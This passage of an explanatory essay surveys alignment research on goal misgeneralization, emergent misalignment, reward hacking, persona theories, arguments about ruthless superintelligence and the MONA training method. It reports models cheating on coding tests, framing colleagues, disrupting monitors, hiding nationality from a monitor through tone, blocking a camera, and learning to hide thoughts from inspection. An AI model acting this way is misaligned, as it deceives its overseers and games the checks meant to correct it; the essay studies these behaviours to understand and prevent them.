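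In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to grab every key. It learned to pursue keys for their own sake, so in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

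More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then find a coin anywhere. Both remedies require someone to have noticed that the agent might learn "go right" as its goal.

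These agents were trained on only one game, and their goals did not extend beyond the current level. Before its later training, a language model has already been trained on text that describes many goals, including pleasing whoever grades its work. OpenAI treats pleasing the grader as another proxy that looks correct in training. Several frontier models, at some points in their training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

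### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow task could change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using a small dataset in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant never warned them. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*.

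The researchers also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset led to broad misconduct. The second control is especially informative because it changed only what the code implied about its author's intentions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the broad misconduct caused by the original insecure-code dataset was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

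*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the second control could also produce misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had requested, then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave almost no misaligned answers. But when they added wording about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, and GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

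Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the data would weaken the effect of the insecure code. They asked the questions both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer as Python text.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
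| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have passed all four models. Fine-tuning on good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them into the original training data. After 10,000 such examples, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 0.4 per cent of the time in the Python format, still more often than when the researchers asked plainly.

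In another experiment, a model learned to write recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. It behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. This looks more like a set of habits that depend on context than a standing goal, which would be the same on both trips. That is somewhat reassuring about link 2, but it makes models harder to test before release.

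### Cheating on coding tests

Developers can easily reward bad behaviour by mistake. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Anthropic studied it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using coding tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. Researchers told the model about three ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, included earlier in its training. The model could make the program exit early with a signal that means success, make every comparison come out as equal, or rewrite the test report to say "passed".

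Reinforcement learning strengthened the cheating, and the models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. Training with a loophole in the scoring was enough to cause this, without the examples of an assistant sabotaging a user's software that Betley's dataset contained.

Anthropic's remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which involves telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, so that a model that cheats is following instructions. Anthropic found that this substantially reduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct, and has used the method to train its commercial models.

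In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study to find out whether the result depended on details of Anthropic's training that outsiders can't see. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used four open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The comparison models went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

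When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them in most runs. The effect on their other behaviour was weaker and very uneven. One of the worst models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo, framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials but gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions only 2.5 per cent of the time. In a second run with the same settings, it framed a colleague in 39 per cent of trials. In two of the four models, training on the synthetic documents raised misalignment even before reinforcement learning, a result Anthropic had not found.

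Inoculation prompting also worked less well. When Golechha and colleagues tried six wordings of the prompt on the 7-billion-parameter model, prompts meant to inoculate it produced the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor. They suspect that a model can memorise three cheats, and that a wider variety would make it learn something more general about cheating. Reward hacking can clearly spread to other misconduct, but we can't yet predict how far in a given model.

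Inoculation can also leave a model with misbehaviour that later prompts trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved much better without that prompt, but telling it to be truthful could trigger misconduct, which the same instruction did not do in the original model. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. The inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time when the model had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 per cent when it had trained on the other model's. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, which is some reason to expect inoculation to work better there.

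### What models read about AI

Much of what people have written about AI describes it going wrong. To test whether such text makes models behave worse, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four models with different amounts of it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that language models process. For two models, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. For a third model, they filtered out most discussion of AI.

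They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. One set of questions came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. A second set came from a textbook, and no synthetic documents had been written for it.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
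|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AI to the training text helped far more than filtering out bad examples. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents, the AI considers the harmful option and rejects it, whereas filtered text contains hardly any such decisions. The benefit persisted after standard later training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the added examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

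One result doesn't fit the idea that models simply behave like the AI they read about. After the later training, the model given extra documents about badly behaved AI did better than the model given ordinary text. The bad behaviour may have been easier to train out because the model already represented it clearly. Documents about well-behaved AI also didn't protect models against emergent misalignment.

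OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI used them in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. It trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

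On the two-option scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the first two copies scored about the same, and both did as well as the third or better. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. This suggests that the documents mostly made safety more prominent in what the model had learned, however the AI in the stories behaved, and that two-option scenarios poorly predict what a model does when it has work to finish.

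Other material has had broader effects. Anthropic midtrained a model on documents that explain the rules it should follow and the reasons for them, then fine-tuned it on examples of good conduct. This reduced misconduct by agents more than fine-tuning alone, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes something like the reverse of emergent misalignment. Using reinforcement learning to strengthen beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved results on dozens of tests in areas outside the training, and the improvement persisted when people tried to undo it with hostile prompts.

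### When 164 examples outweigh a library

Training data often leaves a goal ambiguous, as it did in CoinRun. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) creates a similar ambiguity for language models with up to 110 billion parameters. The model plays a dispatcher who assigns ships' crews to trading runs. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ignores cost and gives priority to the qualified crews that have had the least work that year.

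The researchers first had one copy of the largest model read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the researchers made the two rules conflict, the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Their priorities differed because of what each had read before training on the examples.

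Then Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases where the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The share of decisions that followed the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. In the opposite experiment, 164 examples that favoured the charter cut the profit-seeking copy's preference for profit from 92 to 46 per cent.

The 164 replacements could have a large effect because they fitted only one of the two goals. The other 8,028 examples fitted both equally well, so they provided no evidence about which was right. With the replacements included, only one goal fitted the full set. The same reasoning explains why placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels helped so much.

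The result supports the reply from training data by showing that a few well-chosen examples can correct a model's goal. But it also gives link 3 a plausible mechanism. The few mistaken tests in a coding task work like the 164 examples, and they all reward satisfying the grader over writing correct code. Developers control the content of training, but they may not know about the examples that affect the model's goals most.

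Describing good behaviour was also a weak substitute for demonstrating it. In one experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models that had read about the charter followed the other two clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for models that had not. The benefit shrank when the researchers also removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the reading. Another model, which reasoned before answering, was trained with reinforcement learning instead of examples to imitate. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

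### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, proposes an explanation that covers most of these results. Predicting human text requires predicting the people in it. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, for example, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. Pretraining therefore gives a model a large repertoire of characters, or *personas*, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with that character.

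On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose that a model initially gives a 99 per cent chance to a conscientious Assistant and a 1 per cent chance to a malicious one. A malicious programmer slips in a security flaw half of the time, and a conscientious one does so 1 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of malice = old odds × P(flaw | malicious) / P(flaw | conscientious)

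The ratio on the right is 50, so one flawed program raises the chance of malice from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent, and a second raises it to about 96 per cent. If the user asked for a flawed program, both characters would write one, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay the same. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting this way, and compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

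The account also explains why stories about AI would matter, since a model that learns that the Assistant is an AI will draw on the AI characters in its training data. When Anthropic made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model's output gave the goal as "making paperclips". Anthropic's training seems unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the standard example in stories of AI takeover.

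Studies of models' internal activity support the same conclusion. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on misaligned data and looked for internal features that became more active. These features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening just one in a well-behaved model could make up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and weakening one in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

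If Marks and colleagues are right, misaligned goals should be recognisably human, such as goals driven by ambition or resentment. This would weaken the counting argument, which relies on the vast number of possible goals, most of which no character in any book has had. It would not make the goals safe, because many human characters have standing goals, including ruling the world.

### Evidence against the character account

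Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the account, as would goal-directed behaviour that comes from somewhere other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss possible cases of both.

Models make some very inhuman mistakes. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues regard this as a failure of execution, as when an actor receives contradictory directions. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but their theory becomes difficult to refute if any strange behaviour can be blamed on poor acting.

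In a harder case, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation, in which the user proposed a coin toss. Heads meant that Claude would get a harmless probability question, and tails meant that it had to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time, whereas the pretrained version gave the two results about equal probability across many such tests. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the model has goals beyond those of the characters it plays.

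They describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it has alien goals and plays the Assistant to pursue them. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism for switching characters, such as one that keeps whichever character holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

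Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil character. For each of 822 questions, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on the question and its activity on the misaligned training data. The smaller the distance, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that smaller distances always went with worse answers. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, which tends to strengthen a correlation. Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by recasting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half.

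Li and colleagues also told ordinary models to be evil. These models gave harmful answers too, but distance from the training data no longer predicted which questions got harmful answers. This is good evidence against a single evil character that takes over everywhere, but weaker evidence against the suggestion by Dubiński and colleagues that a model learns different characters for different contexts. The evidence is weaker there because an instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, whereas insecure code mainly teaches a model how the Assistant behaves around code. The distance and persona accounts may also be compatible, since distance could predict where a character appears and persona features could explain what it does there.

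The dispatcher experiment fits neither account easily. After the 164 conflicting examples, the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but it chose profit in its work. Nobody has shown that the character account would have predicted this, though one could describe the resulting character as a hypocrite.

### Much stronger models

Most of these experiments measure what a model writes in a brief exchange. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues tested can choose an option that describes deceiving a developer, but they can't carry it out. It is unclear how closely such answers, or the forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues used, match what a model would do over months of work. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which ran past a coin, couldn't do much harm, but they note that a wrong goal is more dangerous in a more capable agent, which can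 use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Stronger models may also be better at recognising a test. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned model it was under evaluation reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically, although they tried this on only two models and the differences were small. Baines and colleagues cite another Anthropic experiment, from 2026, in which a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions to get it but looked the same as a normal model in conversation. These models learned to misbehave because researchers arranged it, so we can't tell from these experiments how often a capable model would come to do the same in ordinary training.

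The balance between imitation and reinforcement learning may change too. Marks and colleagues note that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could give language models similarly inhuman goals. They did not notice the character account becoming less accurate as the amount of later training grew a great deal in 2025, but they think it plausible that it will.

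A small bias matters more when people trust a system with larger decisions. Owain Evans, who worked on both the original emergent misalignment study and the follow-up, considers today's methods impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for much more capable AI. Qureshi reports one of his examples, in which Claude, an ordinary commercial model, gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

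## Whether trained goals last as AI systems learn beyond human data

Byrnes doubts that the values a model picks up from human text would survive in AI that had learned far more than people know. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he considers two possibilities. In the first, language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, so they stay fairly tame but never reach superintelligence, and researchers eventually build it with another kind of AI. In the second, someone finds a way to take language models far beyond human data. Byrnes argues that both routes depend on learning from results, which by default produces a ruthless agent. He expects the first, but thinks it makes little difference to the outcome.

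Given this either-or, most present evidence can't count against the conclusion. When a language model behaves well, Byrnes can attribute this to imitation and say that the model hasn't yet gone far enough to count. But he says he would definitely be confused by a decent model that had learned everything through reinforcement learning from a random starting point, with no human text. He would probably be confused by one whose reinforcement learning had gone so far that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. The leading language models still start from human text, so they don't provide the first test.

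### The sealed box

Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world inside and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks that language models as we know them could not create new sciences and industries on the scale of what people created between 30,000 BC and today. People did this with much the same brains throughout and without training data from outside.

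Byrnes argues that a model can't keep centuries of unfamiliar science in its context window, so its weights would have to change. The models would have to generate the training data for those changes themselves. Many of their new ideas would be wrong, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. The ideas would therefore have to be tested against results, such as whether a bridge stands up or a prediction comes true. Byrnes says that this test amounts to an objective function. Over the centuries, more and more of the models' knowledge would come through it, until the original human text had almost no influence. He concludes that the box would need ruthless agents at the start or would create them as it ran.

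One reader objected that a perfect imitator of people would fill the box with inventions just as people would, so a model that fails to do so is a poor imitator. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a man called Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but not how Joe changes in between. He argued that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand such students would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of an unfamiliar subject well enough to invent one.

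The reader asked whether models could also learn that process from records of people working over long periods. If so, the models might also pick up human restraint. Byrnes replied with a prediction about what such training would fail to teach, and better models could prove it wrong.

### How human values might wash out

If pretraining counts as one unit of learning and each century in the box adds another, pretraining is diluted to 1/(n + 1) of the total after n centuries, or 1 per cent after 99. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that developers could continue character training throughout. If it made up a tenth of each century's learning, its share of the total would approach 10 per cent instead of shrinking towards zero.

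But the share of the training data that examples make up is a poor measure of their influence. In the ships' dispatcher experiment, 2 per cent of the examples overturned a model's priorities because the other 98 per cent fitted both goals equally well. Something similar could happen in the box. Suppose the models keep a theorem only if a proof-checking program accepts it. The program accepts correct proofs from both honest and ruthless models, so even centuries of correct proofs would not favour ruthlessness. A ruthless model gains an advantage only where it can get something accepted that an honest one would not submit, for example by exploiting a bug in the checker.

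So values should fade faster the more often training rewards cheating. Honesty could also fade by accident if training never exercised it, which is a good reason to continue character training even where cheating is never rewarded.

Byrnes thinks cheating will succeed fairly often. He argues that a smart, ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for a kind one and also use strategies the kind one would reject. Selection by results should therefore be neutral between scheming and honesty at best, and will more likely favour scheming. Byrnes notes that this argument assumes the overseers can't see the agent's thoughts.

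Byrnes also had two objections to continuing character training. The usual method relies on the link in human text between promising honesty and being honest, and there is less reason to expect that link to hold as a model learns beyond that text. Developers could instead have an earlier model, with its weights fixed, judge the newer one's behaviour. But strong training against a fixed judge would teach the newer model to fool it, and weak training would eventually fail to correct the newer model. Another reader expected equally capable AI systems to do the judging. Those judges would not fall behind the model, but they would help only if they had kept their own values.

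The commenter who proposed continued character training also thought that a model's existing values would influence what it learned. People interpret experience through their existing values, which often reinforces those values. They also choose smaller goals that fit their values and notice when pursuing a goal conflicts with them. For example, a doctor trying to shorten waiting times may notice that patients are going home too early and change approach. A model could similarly check its own updates against its character.

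The commenter added that people also learn a great deal from being surprised, which involves neither imitation nor pursuing a goal. Byrnes replied that surprise corrects beliefs about the world but doesn't settle what to do. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the point about the doctor, whose values determine which skills to practise and when to stop.

### Why people are not ruthless

The most natural objection to the either-or is that people built an industrial civilisation by learning from results, yet most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, and that engineers have no equivalent for these. As evidence that the instincts are real, he describes a retired nurse alone with her dying daughter in a blizzard, where nobody will ever know what the nurse does. He predicts that more than 90 per cent of people in her place would try to comfort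 the daughter.

In Byrnes's account, the brain runs a learning algorithm with an unusual reward function, which leads people to care about their friends, feel pride and want to fit in. Evolution found it by blind search. AI developers normally write the reward function themselves, and nobody knows how to write one with the same effect. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats human instincts as a possible starting point for making AI safe and describes how to write code that produces good motives as an unsolved problem. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists but allows that it might require growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

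A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* doubted that any special reward function was needed. The reader argued that people had to seem like trustworthy allies to others who were good at reading them, and that the easiest way to seem trustworthy was to be trustworthy. The reader thought developers could apply the same pressure more effectively, because they can watch everything a model does, inspect its internal activity and rerun a situation with changes.

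Byrnes replied that pretence takes little mental effort, since people switch easily between talking about a television character and talking about the actor. Lying to friends is tiring for emotional reasons that a sociopath would not have. If developers found a scheming model by inspecting it, training a replacement the same way would produce another schemer, and training the model to pass the inspection would teach it to hide its thoughts.

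The warning about hiding is serious, but the claim about the replacement assumes that training for results nearly always produces schemers, which is the point in dispute. The human case shows that an agent that learns from results can stay decent if the rewards are right, but not whether AI companies use such rewards today.

### Mathematics and research in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. No human text contains the solutions to these problems, so progress on them takes systems that began as imitators beyond what people know. This counts against any version of the either-or in which such systems stay close to their training data. Byrnes's standard is higher, because the models in the box would have to decide for themselves which questions were worth asking and invent the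 concepts to answer them. People had already stated the problems Amodei mentions and built much of the mathematics around them.

AI research matches the box more closely, because it requires new methods and its results feed back into AI. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that AI agents in a Princeton project called CRUX wrote research papers that human judges rejected.

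AI does well on more routine research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. Byrnes would put the limit of AI's abilities roughly there, but developers are trying to extend it.

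The box also requires models to learn from their own experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the first results suggested that AI struggled to improve by playing. Such results can depend on how the testers manage a model's memory. MINT Research describes a puzzle benchmark whose official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. Keeping the reasoning, and condensing old material instead of deleting it, raised the model's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Part of what looks like an inability to learn may therefore be a fault in the software around the model. However, better memory management does not make the lasting changes to the weights that Byrnes thinks the box requires.

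### What reinforcement learning adds

Progress in mathematics tests this either-or. If the models' skill comes from imitation, imitation can achieve more than Byrnes supposed. If it comes from learning by results, the models have already had some of the training that is supposed to make them ruthless, and their behavior should show some ruthlessness.

It is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning erases what a model learned in pretraining. Byrnes warns against judging this by computing power, because reinforcement learning can use more of it than pretraining did without having that effect. In reinforcement learning, a long attempt at a task may produce only a pass or a fail, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every word.

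A better measure is how often the pretrained model would have succeeded without the later training. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and the pretrained model gets each step right half of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10^60 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 99 per cent per step, the model completes the proof about 13 per cent of the time. Although this looks like a new ability, someone who could check each step and retry the failures would get the whole proof out of the pretrained model in about 400 tries at single steps. Byrnes would therefore be impressed only by results that no method of sampling could get from the pretrained model. The papers he cites to show that reinforcement learning contributes little mostly date from 2025, so they don't cover newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

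The evidence on conduct is mixed. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes cheats, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models tried to shorten the time it takes to train a small image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, but it also did the most specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

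One would expect training that rewards scores to produce this kind of misconduct, and experiments have shown that reward hacking can spread to other behaviour. But people also cheat, so imitation of people may explain some of it. In both cases, the misconduct was also aimed at succeeding at the current task. The cases are therefore some evidence that learning from results erodes honesty, but little evidence that it has replaced the character models inherited from human data with a ruthless one.

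### Inherited characters and alien motives

Amodei argues that the character models inherit from pretraining has been more durable than the pessimists expected. Like Marks and colleagues, he thinks later training mostly selects among the humanlike characters a model has already learned. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out its methods from the goal alone. If so, a model trained on results does not necessarily learn to pursue them by any means available.

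Amodei still considers misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability, though he rejects the claim that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and as they become able to finish longer tasks, more of those behaviours may become coherent and persistent. A model might act out the science fiction in its training data, or conclude from the way people treat animals that it should exterminate humanity. It might also conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat every other player.

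Amodei's company builds these models, which gives him unusual access to the evidence and a stake in how people interpret it. His argument also concerns AI that is probably similar in form to today's language models, whereas Byrnes expects the danger to come mainly from a different kind of AI. Their views are closest where Amodei predicts that AI may be building its successors without human help within a year or two. If that happened, AI systems would make many of the choices about which character to select, and the good behaviour of models trained by people would be a weaker guide to how later models would behave.

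Carlsmith (2025) offers another defence in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, and accepts that AI's motives may be deeply alien. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Carlsmith reconstructs their argument, training will leave AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to score well, and a superintelligence could bring about the world it most wanted, which would be worthless to people. Carlsmith, who was about to take a job at Anthropic, accepts that slightly wrong goals would be disastrous in an AI that remade the whole future to suit them. But he thinks developers should instead build AI that follows instructions and rejects any option to escape human control.

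Rejecting an option in this way depends more on what the action is than on what it leads to. Someone who refuses to lie will refuse now, even if refusing means they will tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants AI to treat instructions similarly. It would check whether an action follows them, without trying to maximise its obedience over time, so it would accept being switched off even though it could not obey anyone afterwards. It would still plan years ahead if the instructions required it.

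Carlsmith thinks such motives can still work if they contain errors. An image classifier may recognise cats in an inhuman way and make mistakes that no person would, yet still be reliable on most new photographs. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The difference matters only if it arises in dangerous situations that the AI actually meets and leads the AI to do something catastrophic rather than merely strange.

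The comparison with cats works less well when the AI is also searching hard for ways to reach a goal. Suppose its sense of schmonesty wrongly accepts one dishonest plan in a thousand. The error will seldom matter if the AI rarely considers dishonest plans, but if it generates ten thousand of them while looking for a way to make money, it will accept about ten. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". He also says that his argument doesn't rule out a model that fakes good behaviour, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AI that is smarter than people.

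Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, simply because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid such a leap. They could raise an AI's abilities only while it has no way to go rogue, then retrain and retest it at the new level, and keep checking a random sample of its work. These precautions are plausible for moderately advanced AI that people supervise, but nobody could take them with the sealed box, where centuries of new learning happen before anyone looks inside. Carlsmith's reply is therefore best read as a case for supervising AI throughout its learning.

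### Rewarding approval in place of results

An intermediate approach is to let an AI plan ahead but reward only the plans that its overseers can follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method for this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximises

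r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement, so the agent maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this approval without seeing how things turn out.

Suppose a developer trains Dana's assistant with a reward of 1 whenever the calendar shows that she attended her meeting. Booking a coach earns the reward 80 per cent of the time. Asking for permission to edit the attendance records earns it every time, because the assistant can then forge her attendance. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours asking for permission, which has an expected reward of 1 rather than 0.8. Under MONA, the overseer might give the booking 0.8 and the odd request 0.1, since the request has no obvious use. The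 assistant then learns to book the coach, even if the overseer never suspects forgery.

Farquhar and colleagues call a trick that takes several steps, such as getting permission and then forging the entry, a *multi-step reward hack*. They proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but not later situations or rewards. It could still benefit from misleading the overseer about its current action. It could also learn to forge the entry if it already had permission and forging alone scored well, because that takes only one step.

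The researchers tested MONA in three simple settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic rater checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the programs were better.

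In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan, using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances as leaving "very little disposable income". The monitor hardly ever caught this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

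The third setting was a grid on which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box, but the agent could block the camera and push in a second one. The original experiment with a neural-network version of this game used ideal approval, computed from the intended behaviour. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) compared its results with those of a new experiment in which two trained classifiers supplied the approval.

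| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval usually neither completed the task nor cheated. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so its failures mostly reflect too little training. The lack of cheating is weak evidence because the agent had barely learned to do anything.

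MONA depends on approval that isn't based on the results of the agent's actions. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the reward hacking came back. MONA also removes only the incentive to cheat that training creates, so a model whose character already inclines it to cheat may keep doing so.

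The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseers can't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a mistake and later admired. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures were less dangerous, but recommended it for future AI whose plans people could no longer judge.

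MONA can still surpass imitation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from that point on, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. One could then treat the agent as the new expert and repeat the process, a standard way to reach the best possible strategy. But eventually people would be unable to predict how much reward the new expert could earn. They would have to let it act and measure the results, which would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

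## Whether having goals leads to seeking power

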